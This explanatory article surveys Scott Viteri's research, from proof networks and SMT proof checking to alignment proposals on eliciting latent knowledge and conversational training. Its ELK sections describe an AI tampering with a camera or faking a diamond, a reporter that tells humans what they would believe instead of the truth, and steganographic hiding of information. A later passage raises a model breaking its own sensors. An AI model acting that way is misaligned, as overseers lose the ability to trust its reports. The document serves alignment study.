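# Scott Viteri: from mathematical proof to language model alignment

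## Education, work on mathematical proof and the move to AI alignment

Scott Viteri is a computer science researcher who came to AI alignment from mathematical logic. At Stanford University, Viteri worked on proof-checking and program verification until January 2022, then switched to studying how people can understand and steer AI systems. Viteri has published a few papers and a larger number of forum posts. Much of this work concerns how one mind can predict another and how much information passes between them, which Viteri has studied using both formal proofs and neural networks.

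AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend and value. Most current work on it concerns language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text, or token. Developers often train these models further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs and training makes the model more likely to produce outputs like those they rate highly. Viteri has written about alignment mainly on LessWrong, a discussion site used by many AI safety researchers, and the Alignment Forum, its companion site for technical alignment research.

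The earlier work used two tools from logic. A proof assistant, such as Coq or Lean, is software that checks every step of a mathematical proof. A person supplies the proof, usually with some automated help, and a small core program accepts or rejects each inference. An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver needs much less guidance. It takes logical formulas about things such as numbers and arrays and tries to decide whether any values make them all true. Engineers use it to verify software by describing a particular failure as a formula. If no values satisfy the formula, the program cannot fail in that way.

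### From robotics to proof assistants

Most of the chronology comes from Viteri's undated résumé. It links to a paper from August 2022 and uses "this January" to mean January 2022, so it dates from the second half of that year. Viteri studied computer science and electrical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 2014 to 2018. As a first-year student, Viteri joined MIT's team for the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency. Viteri returned to the same laboratory in January 2017 to test how well two humanoid robots, Atlas and Valkyrie, estimated their own physical state.

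Viteri turned to logic in the first half of 2018, with a planning project in Coq. Planners usually break a goal into smaller goals, and Viteri treated that process as a search for a proof, with statements about the world as hints. After a few months at the New England Complex Systems Institute, modelling how wealth spreads across a map, Viteri moved to Carnegie Mellon University in October 2018 to work with Simon DeDeo, a researcher in social and decision sciences who also has a post at the Santa Fe Institute. According to the résumé, the job was to find patterns in Coq proofs that could help automatic theorem proving, though the resulting paper is about human belief.

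Viteri then began a doctorate at Stanford. The résumé gives the start date as September 2019 in its employment section and 2020 in its education section. The earlier date is more likely because the first version of the paper with DeDeo, dated 2 April 2020, already lists Viteri at Stanford's computer science department, and Viteri was in the fourth year of the doctorate in late 2022, which fits a 2019 start.

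Viteri's supervisor was Clark Barrett, who works on automated reasoning. Renaissance Philanthropy's *GNN-SMT* page describes Barrett as an early pioneer of SMT, and Stanford University's *Our People* page lists him as Professor (Research) of Computer Science and a co-director of the university's AI safety centre. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Clark Barrett* page, he says existential risk is one of the centre's concerns and argues for techniques that decompose and explain the behaviour of complicated AI systems.

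### How a long proof can convince a reader

Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs*, start from an argument that goes back to David Hume. If every step in a proof has some chance of error, longer proofs are more likely to contain one. At one error per thousand steps, a proof of more than seven hundred steps probably contains a mistake. Many proofs are far longer than that with every inference written out, yet mathematicians treat proof as the standard of certainty.

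Their answer depends on the difference between how a proof establishes its theorem and how a reader becomes convinced that it has. The proof works by deduction alone, from axioms to conclusion. A reader can also reason backwards, since a claim looks more credible if it leads to something that is plainly right. Viteri and DeDeo call this backward reasoning abduction, following the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce.

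To study that assessment, they turned proofs into networks, with claims as nodes and arrows showing which claims depend on which. Coq makes this possible because it stores a proof as a program, and software can extract the program's syntax tree. Viteri extended an existing plugin to print the trees, and wrote code that merges identical pieces so that each claim appears only once. The paper's first version, *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (2020), gives the example of a proof that four is even. The proof defines evenness (zero is even, and so is any number two greater than an even number), shows that two is even, shows that the sum of two even numbers is even, and applies that result to two and two. The claim that two is even occurs twice in the tree, and the network merges both occurrences into one node.

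Viteri and DeDeo built 48 such networks from Coq proofs of well-known results, among them the Pythagorean theorem, Gödel's first incompleteness theorem and the four colour theorem. They added five human texts: Euclid's *Elements*, Apollonius's *Conics*, Herstein's textbook *Topics in Algebra*, Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and a recent paper in group theory. For these, they traced the dependencies by hand or took them from the author's own references. The first version of the paper had four human texts, including Spinoza's *Ethics*, a work of philosophy in the form of geometric proofs. The final version, published in *Cognition* in 2022, leaves out the *Ethics*.

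The networks have a similar structure. A typical claim depends on about three others, and few depend on many more. Some claims are used far more than others, with a few used hundreds of times as often as the average. Across the Coq proofs, the share of claims with *d* uses falls roughly as *d* to the power −2.15. Viteri and DeDeo connect this pattern to "tinkering and reuse", in which a new claim draws on an earlier result and also on some of the parts used to build that result.

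Reuse matters because it creates several routes between the same two claims. If each step fails one time in a hundred, a single chain of twenty steps fails about 18 percent of the time, while two independent chains of ten steps, either of which would be enough, both fail less than 1 percent of the time. The influence of one claim on another still shrinks exponentially with distance along any one route, but in a suitable network the number of routes also grows exponentially. Where the growth balances the decay, a change of belief in one place can affect the whole proof, which cannot happen in a simple chain. Physicists call such a sudden global change a phase transition, hence the paper's title.

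The model of the reader also comes from physics, where it describes magnets. Each claim is at any moment either "true" or "false" in the reader's mind, and the probability of a whole pattern of beliefs is

P ∝ exp(β Σ J_ij t_i t_j),

where t_i is the state of claim i, J_ij is non-zero if one claim depends on the other, and β is the strength of the connection. The strength corresponds to an error rate per step, ε = 1/(1 + e^(2β)), so β = 0 amounts to guessing and β of about 2.3 to one error in a hundred.

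A simulation visits the claims one by one, about ten times each. If most of a claim's neighbours disagree with it, the claim switches. Otherwise it switches with probability e^(−2βD)/(1 + e^(−2βD)), where D is the number of neighbours that agree with its current state minus the number that disagree. If two neighbours agree and two disagree, D = 0 and the claim switches with probability one half. If three agree and one disagrees, at an error rate of 1 percent, it switches about once in 9,800 visits. The reader's degree of belief in a claim is the share of the time that the claim is "true".

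Viteri and DeDeo gave the simulated reader a mild initial belief of 75 percent in each claim and lowered the error rate from 50 percent to 1 percent. Belief rose sharply once errors fell to about one step in ten. At 1 percent, the reader's belief ended above 99 percent for 36 of the 48 Coq theorems, higher than the reliability of any single step, and above 99.9 percent for 21 of these.

| Proof | Claims in the network | Belief in the theorem at a 1% error rate |
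|---|---|---|
| Gödel's first incompleteness theorem (Coq) | 28,984 | above 99.9% |
| Four colour theorem (Coq) | 12,407 | 98.9% |
| Greatest common divisor algorithm (Coq) | 10,792 | 93.2% |
| Euclid's *Elements* (Greek text) | 475 | above 99.9% |
| Herstein, *Topics in Algebra* | 280 | 95.7% |
| Wiles, Fermat's Last Theorem | 142 | 94.1% |

The human texts are weaker evidence than the Coq proofs. Euclid and Apollonius do very well, but all three modern texts end below 99 percent, so their conclusions are less certain than a single step. This is still far better than Hume's argument implies. If Wiles's 142 claims formed one chain, belief in the theorem would be about 24 percent. Viteri and DeDeo attribute Wiles's result partly to the writing. An author addressing experts does not cite a common lemma every time it is used, so the network lacks the heavily used claims that would multiply the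 routes through it. That is plausible, though it also means that the most striking results depend on proofs written in more detail than anyone reads. The Coq version of Euclid has nearly 400 steps for each numbered claim in the original. Viteri and DeDeo place human reasoning somewhere between these two levels of detail and argue that the features common to both probably hold there as well.

The proofs also fall into modules, groups of claims with many connections to each other and few to claims outside the group. In the simulations, belief in a whole module changes far more easily than belief in the same number of claims picked at random, so a reader can settle one part of a proof while remaining unsure about the rest. This gives some support to a distinction mathematicians already make between local errors, which can be repaired in place, and global errors, which invalidate the whole argument.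 On this account, the dangerous errors are those at the bottlenecks between modules.

The other result is what Viteri and DeDeo call the abductive paradox, in which more confidence in either direction of reasoning raises overall confidence up to a point and then, unexpectedly, lowers it. For the four colour theorem, with deductive confidence fixed at 90 percent, the reader's final certainty climbs above 90 percent as abductive confidence rises, but begins to drop once abductive confidence reaches about 99 percent and is back below 90 percent by 99.99 percent. A reader with that much faith in intuition who comes to doubt the conclusion also doubts every step beneath it, and the axioms have too little weight to counter that doubt. Excessive trust in deduction has a similar effect, because a reader who doubts one step then doubts everything that follows from it, however sensible the consequences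 look.

The model assumes that belief in a claim depends only on its immediate neighbours, and that support adds up piece by piece. A reader who accepts one of two necessary premises therefore becomes more inclined to accept the conclusion, which is psychologically reasonable but logically invalid. More importantly, the network amplifies whatever leaning the reader starts with, whether towards truth or falsehood. Nothing in the simulation depends on whether a step is correct, so an invalid proof with the same network structure could be just as convincing. Viteri and DeDeo acknowledge this, and note that testing whether fatal errors show up in the network's structure would require a collection of failed proofs, which they did not have.

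They also did not test readers. They cite education research in which students, including doctoral students in mathematics, use examples and computation as well as logic to judge whether a result is true. Their own evidence shows that real proofs have a structure that could make this kind of reader certain, but not that mathematicians actually become certain this way. The paper's closing suggestion, that everyday beliefs may become firm in the same way, has even less support. Spinoza's *Ethics* was the only non-mathematical text in either version, and the final belief for it, 90.6 percent, was the lowest of all.

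### Making a solver's answer checkable

At Stanford, Viteri encountered a more practical version of the problem of trusting a long chain of reasoning. When an SMT solver finds values that satisfy a formula, anyone can substitute them and check. When it reports that no such values exist, the user has to trust the solver. This second answer is usually the one that matters, because it means that a program is safe. Barbosa, Reynolds and colleagues give the example of a tool that checks whether an access policy exposes sensitive data in *Flexible Proof Production in an Industrial-Strength SMT Solver*. Industrial solvers are so large and complicated that verifying their code directly is often impractical.

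Alternatively, the solver can produce a proof with each answer, and a separate program can check it. The checker can be much simpler than the solver, which leaves less code to trust. One checker has about 5,500 lines of C++, plus 2,000 lines that define the proof rules, according to slides from the Topos Institute (2023). A proof assistant can also check the proof, using its core program to verify every inference.

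Viteri's part, according to the résumé, was to implement a calculus for SMT solving in Lean, so that Lean could check proofs from the solver CVC4. A calculus here is a set of rules for deriving one formula from others. With those rules, Lean can replay the solver's argument without relying on the solver's code. CVC4's project page lists integers, real numbers, arrays, text strings and fixed-length binary numbers among the kinds of data the solver can handle.

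The paper linked under this item is by Barbosa and colleagues and appeared at the International Joint Conference on Automated Reasoning (IJCAR) in August 2022. It has thirteen authors, with Viteri tenth and Barrett last. It is about the solver cvc5, which succeeded CVC4 and replaced its proof system. In a simple example from the paper, the solver is given the statement f(b) + f(a) < f(a − 0) + f(b). It reorders the first sum, simplifies a − 0 to a, and reaches the false statement that a quantity is less than itself. The detailed proof records a justification for each rewrite.

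In tests on problems from a standard collection, Barbosa and colleagues obtained 145,683 proofs, of which 120,473, or about 83 percent, were fully detailed. Each of the rest had at least one step that the checker had to accept without verifying. Producing full proofs made solving 1.8 times slower on most kinds of problem and 3.9 times slower on those with fixed-length binary numbers. The paper describes the connection to Lean 4 as still in development and reports no results for it, so it does not show how far Viteri's Lean code got. This work has continued at Stanford. *Lean-SMT*, from 2025, translates a goal in Lean into an SMT problem and rebuilds the solver's proof as an ordinary Lean proof.

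In these years, Viteri also worked with Oded Padon to develop a way of moving between first-order logic, which machines handle well, and the more expressive higher-order logic when verifying a program. Their examples came from VeriBetrKV, a data-storage program with a formal proof of correctness. Viteri also wrote an algorithm that looks for subroutines shared by many small programs, and co-wrote a neural auto-completion tool that used the text on both sides of a gap.

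### The change of direction in 2022

In January 2022 Viteri moved from formal verification to alignment, which he believed, according to his résumé, "is the most morally significant project that I could be working on". He gave his goal there as reducing existential risk from AI by augmenting human intelligence, and described his immediate research as training a machine learning model to bridge the worldviews of two different intelligences. Both earlier lines of work were published after the switch, so the publication dates make the change look later and more gradual than it was.

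Early in his alignment work, Viteri won a $10,000 prize from the Alignment Research Center for a proposal on getting an AI to report what it knows. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on risks from advanced AI, recommended a grant of $153,820 to Stanford for alignment research by Barrett and Viteri. Barrett's group mainly worked on automated reasoning, and the grant made alignment a formal part of its work. Barrett and Max Lamparth, a Stanford researcher who works on the safety of language models, later co-authored Viteri's paper on training a model to answer from its written reasoning alone.

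Viteri's résumé from late 2022, the fourth year of the doctorate, lists mentoring for the introductory reading programme AGI Safety Fundamentals and a teaching assistantship on STS 10SI, Stanford's introductory course on AI alignment. It lists a graduate course on alignment, planned for the following spring, only as an application in progress.

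## Translating between human and AI beliefs

Viteri's first alignment work was on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows rather than what a human observer would believe. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, described the problem in December 2021 and soon offered prizes for solutions. Viteri's entry was an attempt to translate an AI's beliefs into human ones by comparing how each set changes over time. The later posts develop several versions of that idea and end with a proposal to connect human brains to neural networks.

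### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. Part of the AI, the predictor, takes a possible plan and predicts what the camera will show if the AI carries it out. People judge the predicted footage, and the AI looks for plans whose footage they would approve. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somehow.

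An obvious remedy is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. But developers can only train it on cases where people already know the answer, and two different kinds of reporter do equally well on those. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that. The two disagree only when the footage fools people. If the people labelling the training data ever make mistakes, training favours the simulator because it reproduces those mistakes.

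Christiano and colleagues treat the search for a solution as a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker looks for a possible case, however unlikely, in which it fails. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a proposal earned a prize if the judges thought it overcame all the counterexamples listed so far, so winning did not require solving ELK. According to the Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, Viteri won $10,000 in the first round, in which the judges assessed 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 in total. The full contest drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000.

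Viteri also influenced another winning idea. In a comment on the Alignment Research Center announcement, a researcher who posts as davidad estimated that without an earlier comment by Viteri, he would have been about half as likely to come up with his prize-winning idea. Davidad suggested giving Viteri a quarter of the prize, and believed that the Center had done so.

### An agent as a loop

The model behind Viteri's proposal comes from programming. A read-eval-print loop is the familiar prompt at which a programmer types a command, the computer evaluates it and prints the result, and the cycle starts again. In *REPL's* (2022), posted that February under the username scottviteri, Viteri describes an agent X in the same way, with three functions:

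- Readₓ : S → Oₓ turns the state of the world into an observation.
- Evalₓ : Sₓ × Oₓ → Sₓ combines what the agent already believes with the observation to give an updated belief.
- Printₓ : Sₓ → Aₓ turns a belief into an action.

Here S is the set of possible world states, Sₓ is the set of the agent's possible internal states, and Oₓ and Aₓ are the sets of its possible observations and actions. Many world states can produce the same observation, which is why a camera image can be misleading.

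A thermostat illustrates one time step. The house is in some state s, and the thermostat holds a record of the temperature. Read reduces the state of the house to a single number, 17 degrees. Eval replaces the old record with the new one. Print turns the record into an action, switching on the heating. The world's transition function, T : S × Aₓ → S, then takes the state and the action and produces the next state, in which the house is slightly warmer.

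The environment has the same structure as the agent. Each keeps a state, sends its output to the other and updates on what it receives. Viteri pictures this as a game tree in which each player chooses the other's next branch. The timing in this symmetrical version differs slightly from the step-by-step version, because both sides act at the same time from the states they already have, rather than the agent updating its beliefs before it acts.

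Two readers raised questions that Viteri did not answer in the thread. One of them, Julian Schrittwieser, asked how the model differs from standard reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment and learns from rewards. The post contains part of an answer. The model has no built-in reward, although one could define a reward from the history of actions. The model also represents the agent's beliefs separately, which ELK requires.

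A reader called TLW objected that the model allows unlimited computation in each time step without penalty. This matters more for ELK because several of the Alignment Research Center's counterexamples assume that simulating a human is simpler and faster than translating honestly, and a model that ignores the amount of computation cannot represent that difference.

### From the loop to a proposal

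*REPL's and ELK*, Viteri's follow-up post, puts a human H and a machine M in the same world. The human has a utility function U_H, which scores states of the world as the human understands them. The aim is to learn a translation F : S_M → S_H from machine beliefs to human beliefs. The machine could then score its beliefs by translating them and applying U_H. Viteri calls F an ontology map, where an ontology is the set of concepts an agent uses to describe the world.

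One way to learn F would be to record which human and machine beliefs tend to occur together. Viteri rejects this in the contest entry, *Abstraction, Agents, and ELK*, because F would lose what only the machine knows. If the AI has noticed a faulty camera and the human has not, the AI's belief that "the camera is faulty" occurs together with the human's belief that "all is well", and F would learn to translate the first as the second.

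Viteri's alternative is to match beliefs by their relationships to other beliefs. Given two unlabelled diagrams of the same shape, a person can often tell which points correspond from the arrows alone. The arrows here are the Eval steps. Starting from a machine belief s_m, there are two routes to a human belief one step later:

- Let the machine update, then translate: h₁ = F(Eval_M(s_m, o_M)).
- Translate, then let the human update: h₂ = Eval_H(F(s_m), o_H).

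The observations o_M and o_H come from the same state of the world. Training adjusts F to minimise

Dist(h₁, h₂) + λ |U(h₁) − U(h₂)|,

where Dist measures how far apart the two human beliefs are. The second term, with weight λ, makes errors more costly when they affect something the human values.

The structure of two agents' beliefs does not always determine the correct translation between them. Viteri gave the example of two agents whose only beliefs are "diamond" and "no diamond", where a map that swaps the two fits as well as the correct one. The utility term does not help, because it compares two outputs of the same map, and both would be swapped. An AI using the swapped map would value the diamond's absence. Viteri assumed that real beliefs have enough connections to prevent exact ties between maps.

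A short derivation, which is not in the posts, shows that the human simulator is also a perfect solution. If the machine's state records everything the human has seen, F can map each machine state to the belief the human would hold at that moment. The first route then gives the human's next belief. The second route gives the same belief, because Eval_H produces the human's next belief from the current one. Both terms are therefore zero, even when the camera shows a fake diamond.

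The contest entry requires F to be reversible, which would exclude this solution because a reversible map must translate tampered and untampered situations differently. But Viteri withdrew the original reason for that requirement. Viteri also expected many machine states to share one human state when the human's picture is simpler, which a reversible map does not allow. The entry's main defence against tampering is that a belief in tampering should have different connections from a belief that all is well. Viteri wrote "I am unsure about this" of tampering that no later action could reveal.

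Readers of *REPL's and ELK* pointed out that the method needs access to a "state according to the human", but no one can give a real person a complete machine belief and ask what follows from it. Developers would first have to train a model of a human. Paul Christiano, who wrote the ELK report with Cotra and Xu, raised a similar problem in an exchange collected in *All of scottviteri's Comments + Replies*. He asked how an algorithm that Viteri had sketched in the comments on ELK could have access to the true function from world states to video. In the same exchange, davidad objected that the algorithm's prediction functions produced only opaque internal states, so nothing could test them. The contest entry has a fourth function, Extract, which allows such a test by turning a belief into an expected observation.

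Viteri replied to the readers by describing an experiment in progress that used Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The simulated human saw the majority value in each 5-by-5 square, and the simulated AI saw it in each 3-by-3 square, which gave the AI a finer view. Each would learn to predict its own observations, and a learned F would then connect the two. The experiment would test whether the AI's translated beliefs helped the simulated human predict what it would see next. Even success would have left the diamond problem open, because a false belief can still correctly predict a faked camera feed.

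### Three ontology maps

In a later post, *Conversationism*, Viteri compares several versions of the ontology map. He now models each agent as just a set of states and a rule for moving from one state to the next, T_H for the human and T_M for the machine. Each version is a commutative diagram, in which two routes between the same points must give the same result.

The earliest version translates a machine state into a human state, lets the human take a step, and translates back. The result should match the machine's own step:

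G(T_H(F(s))) ≈ T_M(s), with F : S_M → S_H and G : S_H → S_M.

It fails through steganography, the hiding of information inside a message or state that appears to be about something else. F can store the whole machine state in a part of the human's beliefs that the human's step doesn't change, such as details about a moon of Jupiter. G then recovers the machine state from those details and computes the machine's step itself, which produces a perfect match without using the human's reasoning.

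The Alignment Research Center used almost the same counterexample against a popular family of contest proposals, which rewarded a reporter for giving answers that helped a second AI. A reporter could pass information to that AI by choosing particular wording or by inventing facts about the dark side of the moon. Restricting the questions to relevant ones helps, but when people cannot rule out tampering, what the camera shows does not constrain many relevant facts either. Steganography, the hiding of messages inside ordinary text, became a concern again in Viteri's later work on the written reasoning of language models.

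Viteri next removed G, leaving the one-way abstraction map used in the ELK proposal:

F(T_M(s)) ≈ T_H(F(s)).

Viteri compares T_M to quantum mechanics and T_H to Newtonian mechanics. F summarises the detailed state as masses and energies, and applying T_M and then F should give the same result as applying F and then T_H. Without G to decode a message, there is no benefit to hiding information, but discarding it is no longer penalised. For example, when F gives probabilities over human states, it can map every machine state to the same uniform distribution. If T_H only rearranges the human states, that distribution doesn't change and the error is zero.

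The contest entry had described a similar failure, in which F translates everything as the heat death of the universe. Viteri answered that a person who believed the heat death had happened would change their mind on seeing a sun. His answer depends on observations, which the simplified diagrams leave out.

Erik Jenner, who was working on similar diagrams, replied that the remedy is to choose some information that matters and require the abstraction to keep it, such as enough to predict that a model performs well on certain inputs. Beyond that, Jenner wanted the abstraction to be as small as possible while still useful. Viteri wanted to translate the whole human ontology, so any loss of information was a drawback. An example in *Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams* helps show what "useful" means here. A robot that tracks only whether it has caught a ball cannot predict much, while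 one that tracks the ball's position and velocity in three dimensions can predict its path, ignoring air resistance.

Viteri's last version, the prediction map, reverses both translations. The human's state goes into the machine, the machine takes a step, and the result comes back:

G(T_M(F(s))) ≈ T_H(s), with F : S_H → S_M and G : S_M → S_H.

Using a calculator is an everyday example. F is typing in the sum, T_M is the calculator running, and G is reading the display. The display should show the number the person would have reached alone.

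*Conversationism* tests the idea on a human with five states. States 0, 1 and 2 form one cycle, and states 3 and 4 form another. The machine has six states in a single cycle. Viteri wanted F to spread each human state evenly over the machine states that share its rhythm:

| Human state | Next human state | Possible machine states | Machine states one step later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0, 3 | 1, 4 |
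| 1 | 2 | 1, 4 | 2, 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2, 5 | 3, 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0, 2, 4 | 1, 3, 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 1, 3, 5 | 2, 4, 0 |

The human and machine steps match exactly. One machine step turns the machine states for human state 0 into those for human state 1, and the same holds in every row. Translating back is the difficult part, and a calculation that is not in the post shows how difficult. Suppose all five human states are equally likely and F picks one machine state at random from the row. If G receives machine state 1 after the machine's step, the original was either human state 0, which produces that result half the time, or human state 3, which produces it a third of the time. The odds are 60 to 40 in favor of state 0, and every other machine state favors the longer cycle by the same odds. G's best strategy is therefore always to guess the longer cycle, which is right 60 percent of the time but always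 wrong when the original was state 3 or 4.

If F instead passes on the exact probabilities, a flexible enough G can identify the original state every time, because the five rows are all different. Viteri called the result "horrible, horrible steganography". Even a machine with two states could carry any amount of information, because a probability such as 0.3172 can serve as a code. Random sampling prevents this, though Viteri found the available ways of training with it ad hoc. With sampling, the machine's step would still contribute nothing in this example. There are six machine states for five human ones, so F can give each human state its own label and G can look up the correct next state.

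Viteri concluded that only the networks' capacity and learning tendencies limit hidden information, and gave up on using the shape of the diagram to prevent steganography. Viteri kept the prediction map as a description of learning, in which an agent hands part of its thinking to an outside process that has learned to predict it.

### Enlarging the human mind

By this point Viteri thought aligning a separate superintelligent agent was "somewhat doomed". On that approach, Viteri considered the human simulator problem basically unsolvable, and none of the diagrams addressed it. Viteri proposed making a human superintelligent instead, so that the person whose values were at stake would have the extra computing power. This mostly avoids the ELK problem rather than solving it, since a person who relies on an artificial predictor still has to know when to trust it.

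The prediction map also needs some version of T_H that a computer can learn from. Viteri considered partial substitutes, such as a heart-rate monitor or a language model trained on one person's writing, but doubted that they captured enough of what a person cares about. Brain recordings seemed more promising to him.

In February 2023 Viteri and others proposed placing electrodes in a person's brain and connecting them to a neural network. The network would predict the brain's activity and send its predictions back as electrical signals. A fast enough network might supply the results of some thoughts before the brain had finished computing them. The authors called the idea highly speculative and noted that they were not neuroscientists.

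They based the plan on Neuralink's brain implant hardware, which could read from about 3,000 electrodes. Predicting a brain of about 80 billion neurons from so few points looks extremely difficult, so they proposed joint training, in which the brain and the network would adapt to each other. The brain could learn to send the network the signals that produced the most useful predictions. They suggested testing this by having one artificial network help another through a small number of connections, with and without joint training.

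To estimate roughly how much data they would need, they assumed that predicting brain activity would take as much data as training GPT-3, about 5 × 10¹² bits. Three thousand electrodes read ten times a second give 30,000 bits a second, so collecting the data would take about 1.7 × 10⁸ seconds. The post converts this to 17 years, but the correct figure is about 5.4 years. The correction makes the plan look less distant, though the assumption that a bit of brain activity is as useful for training as a bit of text is a much larger source of uncertainty. They also warned that sparse recordings might be like single random pixels from a video, and that concepts might move between neurons faster than the network could follow.

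Writing to the brain was a greater obstacle, because joint training depends on it. Neuralink had designed its chip to stimulate through every channel but had not demonstrated this, and according to the paper, existing two-way systems had 128 electrodes. Neuralink's first human implant, in January 2024, had 1,024 electrodes. The patient used it to control a computer cursor, which requires only reading from the brain. With 1,024 electrodes, collecting the same data would take about 15 years.

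The authors also saw a risk to the person's values. Starting from a pretrained language model would reduce the data needed, but passing brain activity through the model's existing concepts might distort the person's own. Viteri also objected to the design because a single pair of translations made the exchange one-sided. He wanted the human and the AI each to gain from it and to call on the other when useful. This idea led to conversationism, his proposal to train AI systems through two-way conversation.

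## Whether an AI can be raised like a child

By 2023, the work on ontology maps and brain interfaces had convinced Viteri that a human and an AI should learn to predict each other. He then asked whether an AI could learn values as a child does, by growing up among people who talk to it. He sketched a training plan, then wrote an essay on why an AI's upbringing should matter more than its design.

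### A childhood of conversations

The plan in *Conversationism* begins with a "toddler", for which Viteri suggests GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters. A select group of "parents" talks with the model, which is trained to predict the conversation. Parents could begin their messages with a secret code to prevent strangers from posing as them. As the model matures, it can ask to read parts of the internet or to chat with a wider and less carefully vetted group of people. At school age, it learns from conversations with language models of similar ability. Eventually it is useful enough that the public will pay to talk to it, and it spends some of the income on conversations with people and models it chooses. Viteri considers it a functioning member of society at that point.

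Viteri objected to yes/no ratings because they carry very little information, and he thought raising a child that way would also be unkind. In a comment on the later essay, he measured communication by how many times a message halves the receiver's uncertainty. By that measure, a yes/no rating carries at most one bit. If a model gives each word of a parent's reply a one-in-eight chance, each word carries three bits, and a twenty-word reply carries sixty. But most of those sixty bits may concern grammar or the weather, rather than whether a person approved, as the bit in a rating does. Training on prediction error gives every bit the same weight. Conversation therefore offers far more to learn from, but doesn't show the model which part is about values.

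Viteri saw cost as the most obvious problem, because good parents would have to spend a lot of time talking to the model. He proposed "GPT-Nanny", a language model fine-tuned on high-quality parenting scripts. Alignment researchers would then try to get better feedback for the same money. This would make the plan cheaper, but someone would still have to decide what good parenting is and check that GPT-Nanny had learned it. Viteri expected readers to find it naive to try to make an AI nice by treating it nicely, but he had trouble imagining any other way to do it.

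### Why upbringing might outweigh design

In *Nature < Nurture for AIs* (2023), Viteri argues that nurture matters more than nature for a sufficiently capable AI. Nurture means the training data and procedure, while nature means the hardware, the transformer (the network design behind current language models) and gradient descent (the method that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors). Viteri accepts that computers are faster than brains and learn differently, and that models trained only to predict text seem quite alien. With so many differences, he says, nobody should expect an AI to resemble a person unless something selects for the resemblance.

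His candidate is competence. The most capable AI systems use nearly the same architecture, and accurate image classifiers tend to develop the same internal features, such as detectors for curves. Viteri concludes that the minds that work well occupy a fairly small part of the space of possible minds.

He then extends this to values. Many alignment researchers hold that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal. Viteri replies that values are built from concepts, since an AI that wants paperclips must have a concept of a paperclip. If competence influences which concepts an agent forms, he sees no reason why it shouldn't also influence which ones the agent values. But while concepts limit what an agent can want, agents with the same concepts can still have opposing goals. Two chess players, for example, share the concept of checkmate, and each wants to checkmate the other.

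The argument therefore rests mostly on cooperation. Viteri imagines a history in which octopuses invent the transformer, and expects that by then they would have "reasonably human values". To get that far, they would need computers, chip factories, worldwide supply chains and some way of agreeing on prices, all of which take cooperation on a huge scale. Cooperation gets harder as groups grow. An agent can trust an exact copy of itself, because the copy will make the same choice, but trust is much harder in a large group where a single defector can ruin everything. Viteri sees human progress as cooperation among larger and larger groups, and notes that this closely resembles the moral idea of widening the circle of those who count.

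Viteri adds in an appendix that cooperating systems waste less energy on internal conflict, so they should win once competition is strong enough, and that competition grows as communication does. He acknowledges that a civilisation devoted to paperclips could also coordinate very well, so he would still need to show that cooperation leads to human values, which he leaves for a later post. Slave economies coordinated trade across oceans, which is a reason to doubt that it does.

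The octopuses also create a problem for the essay's title. They have neither human brains nor a human upbringing, so if competition still leads them to human values, nurture matters as little as nature in their case.

Viteri works on alignment because he expects AI to be able to destroy people before competition has had time to select for good values, since silicon is so much faster than brains. He thinks wisdom takes longer to select for because it is intelligence aimed at a longer time scale. He pictures an AI that one day regrets "its teenage years where it killed people", and says alignment researchers must make sure it becomes wise before it becomes powerful. Upbringing would then matter most in the dangerous early period. This version of the argument is easier to defend because it requires only that training shapes the values of early systems.

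Viteri bases that claim on the bitter lesson, Richard Sutton's argument that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. If brains and neural networks both learn nearly everything from scratch, their data should explain most of what they become. Viteri suggests predicting what a chatbot will say about ancient Rome by reading about ancient Rome rather than by studying the model's weights. This works well for facts but less well for values, because a model that predicts both kind and cruel writers has to learn how both think.

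### A loop for learning from experience

Steven Byrnes, who writes about the safety of brain-like AI, pressed Viteri in the comments to say what kind of AI he had in mind. Viteri's answer was a training loop with three labelled sections of text, called Observation, State and Action. The State is a summary that the model writes for itself. Each cycle works as follows:

1. The model starts with a fresh context that contains only its last summary.
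2. An observation arrives, and training adjusts the model's weights so that it would have predicted the observation better from the summary.
3. The model writes a new summary and an action, and the action affects what it observes next.

In symbols, training reduces

L = −log P(oₜ₊₁ | sₜ),

where sₜ is the summary and oₜ₊₁ is the next observation. Because the model no longer sees the earlier text, the summary has to contain whatever will help it predict. Viteri's later paper on written reasoning uses a similar loop.

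Viteri expected the model to choose actions that made its surroundings more predictable, because training would then change it less. The commenter tailcalled replied that standard language model training doesn't have this effect, and that if it did, the easiest way for a model to make its environment predictable would be to break its own sensors. Viteri asked in reply whether language models learn to break their sensors, and agreed that his proposal was not standard.

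Byrnes supported tailcalled's argument with an example. Suppose 99.9 percent of the training strings start with AB and continue with ten random characters, while the rest start with AC and continue with nothing but Cs. A model that picked tokens to make later text predictable would follow A with C, but a next-token predictor gives B a 99.9 percent chance because B usually comes next. Viteri accepted this for ordinary models but said his loop was different because it separates actions from observations.

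The proposal still fails with that separation. The formula directly trains the model to predict, but not to write useful summaries or choose good actions. Viteri said that the effect on actions would be indirect, and that he might be wrong. If he was wrong, the loop doesn't train the model to act in any particular way. But if training does affect actions as he expected, tailcalled's objection applies in full, because disconnecting the camera would make its picture perfectly predictable.

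### What a childhood presupposes

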